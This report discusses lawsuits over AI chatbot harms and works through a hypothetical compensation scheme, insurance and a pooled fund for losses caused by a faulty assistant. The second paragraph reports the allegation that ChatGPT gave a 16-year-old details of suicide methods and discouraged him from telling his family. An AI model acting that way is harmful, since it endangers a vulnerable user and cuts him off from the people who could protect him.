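The best-known American cases concern young people. Xiao and colleagues report that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI for negligence after her son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Pi and colleagues note that Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before resolving any of the individual cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and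 Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlements, no jury will decide in these cases whether the companies were liable.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and its chief executive over their son's death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing among other things that he broke its terms of use. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* lists changes the company announced after the boy's death, including easier access to emergency services. It found no report of a ruling or payment.

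Claims over an AI system's false statements have failed when nobody believed the statements. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer quickly realized it was false, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

The lawsuits leave many moderate losses uncompensated. A £900 loss does not justify the years of litigation that a death might, and under the new EU rules it may not count as damage.

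### A scheme for one faulty version

An operator could fill this gap with its own compensation scheme. Suppose a million people pay £20 a month for a household assistant that reads their letters and reminds them of deadlines. For five weeks, a faulty version swaps the day and month in some dates, so a bill due on 7 May (07/05) goes into the calendar for 5 July. The fault gives 40,000 users at least one wrong date.

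The operator rolls back the version, corrects the calendars and notifies the 40,000. The correction arrives in time for 7,800 of them. The other 32,200 have missed a deadline and fall into three groups.

| Missed deadline | What the operator provides | People helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household bill | £15, paid automatically | 30,000 | £450,000 |
| Insurance renewal, tax return or benefits appeal | The loss found in an individual review, £1,500 on average | 500 of 2,000 | £750,000, plus £240,000 for the reviews |
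| Hospital appointment, court hearing or funeral | Practical support worth £1,000 on average | 200 | £200,000 |
| Total | | 30,700 | £1,640,000 |

The people who missed a bill reminder lost similar, small amounts. Suppose about 60% of them had to pay a £12 late fee, and the rest paid on time anyway or had a lenient creditor. The operator pays all 30,000 people £15 each, which covers the fee and adds £3 for their trouble. This sends £180,000 to people who paid no fee. But when most of the group lost money, automatic payment is still better than asking people to claim by letter, because few would reply. The operator should pay in cash and not ask anyone to give up other claims in return.

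Losses from the more important deadlines range from nothing to many thousands of pounds, so a caseworker phones all 2,000 people. Of these, 800 make a claim. The caseworker checks each claim against the stored letter, the wrong calendar entry and documents such as a tax penalty notice, and accepts 500. Anyone who disagrees with the result can appeal to an adjudicator who does not work for the company.

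The operator should ask people in the last group what would help before it sends them money. Someone who missed a scan mainly needs another one soon, so the operator can pay for a private appointment. If someone missed a court hearing, it can pay for a lawyer to ask for a new one. Nobody can repeat a missed funeral, but a senior employee can apologise in person, and the operator can offer counselling. Courts and ombudsmen also award money for distress, so the operator should be willing to pay it.

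The scheme costs £1.64 per subscriber, or about 8% of one month's revenue. A £5 credit for every subscriber would have a face value of £5 million, but someone whose home insurance had lapsed before a fire would receive only £5.

### Testing the scheme against objections

Compensation attracts fraud, as false claims over payment protection insurance showed. Automatic payments are fairly safe because the operator lists the recipients from its own logs and accepts no applications. Claimants in the reviewed cases cannot invent a wrong calendar entry after the event, but they can exaggerate what it cost them. If one in ten accepted claims were false, the operator would lose about £75,000. An extra £150 check on each of the 800 claims would cost £120,000, so the operator should use it only for large or suspicious claims.

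Some claimants would have missed their deadline even without the fault. Suppose a woman's home insurance lapsed after a wrong reminder, and a burst pipe then caused £8,000 of damage. She had renewed on time in three of the past four years, so the chance that she would have done so again is roughly 75%. A man with the same loss had renewed on time only once in four years, so his chance is 25%. A court that relied on these figures would award her £8,000 and him nothing.

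The operator could instead pay each claimant in proportion to the probability, which would give her £6,000 and him £2,000. Over many cases, the total would match the harm the fault had caused. But the woman would get less than a court would probably award her, and she might reasonably sue. A better rule is to pay in full when the probability is above 50% and in proportion when it is below. These two claimants would then receive £10,000 between them, £2,000 more than the expected harm. The operator created the uncertainty, so it is fair for it to bear the extra cost.

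The cost objection is strongest for severe harm. If the assistant had misread dosages instead of dates and caused 50 strokes, compensation of £500,000 each would come to £25 million. A start-up could not pay this, and the prospect might lead even a large company to stop its assistant from answering medical questions, including those it answers well. The operator of a free service has no subscription income to fund small payments, so it could reasonably limit its scheme to serious harm. Companies also most need someone to share the cost when the harm is serious.

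### Insurance and pooled funds

Liability insurance normally pays what a company legally owes, so it may not cover voluntary payments like those in the scheme above. Many policies also forbid admitting fault without the insurer's consent, which could delay a frank notice to users. An operator should negotiate both points before it needs the policy. It should also check that its policy covers AI, because American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies since January 2026. Some specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI errors.

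Insurers have reason to be cautious, because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI fault that costs £1 million. If the faults are independent, the insurer pays about £10 million a year and almost never more than £20 million. If all 1,000 companies use one model and a bad update affects every one of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the remaining year. The average annual payout is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a £1 billion loss in one year.

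Insurers can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers they cover on any one model, or by requiring customers to stagger their updates. Staggering updates would also expose fewer people, which makes every other part of the repair easier.

A pooled fund can pay people when no insurer or solvent company is available. America's Vaccine Injury Compensation Program collects a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. It publishes a table of injuries with a time limit for each. If a listed injury appears within its time limit after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it, unless there is good evidence of another cause. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

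An AI fund of this kind could help people harmed by a company that has since gone bankrupt, or by a copy of an open-weight model whose host has disappeared. A levy of 10p a month on 50 million subscriptions would raise £60 million a year. But a table of injuries works for vaccines because doctors know which few reactions each vaccine can cause, while a general chatbot can give wrong advice about almost anything. A fund would be easier to run for a narrow use, such as apps that advise on medicines, where experts could list dangerous drug combinations and the injuries they cause.

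A flat levy would also make careful companies pay for careless ones. The fund could instead charge more to companies with frequent faults and less to those that keep good logs and find affected users quickly. If the company responsible for the harm is still solvent, the fund should also recover its payments from that company. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to let the fund compensate their users for them.
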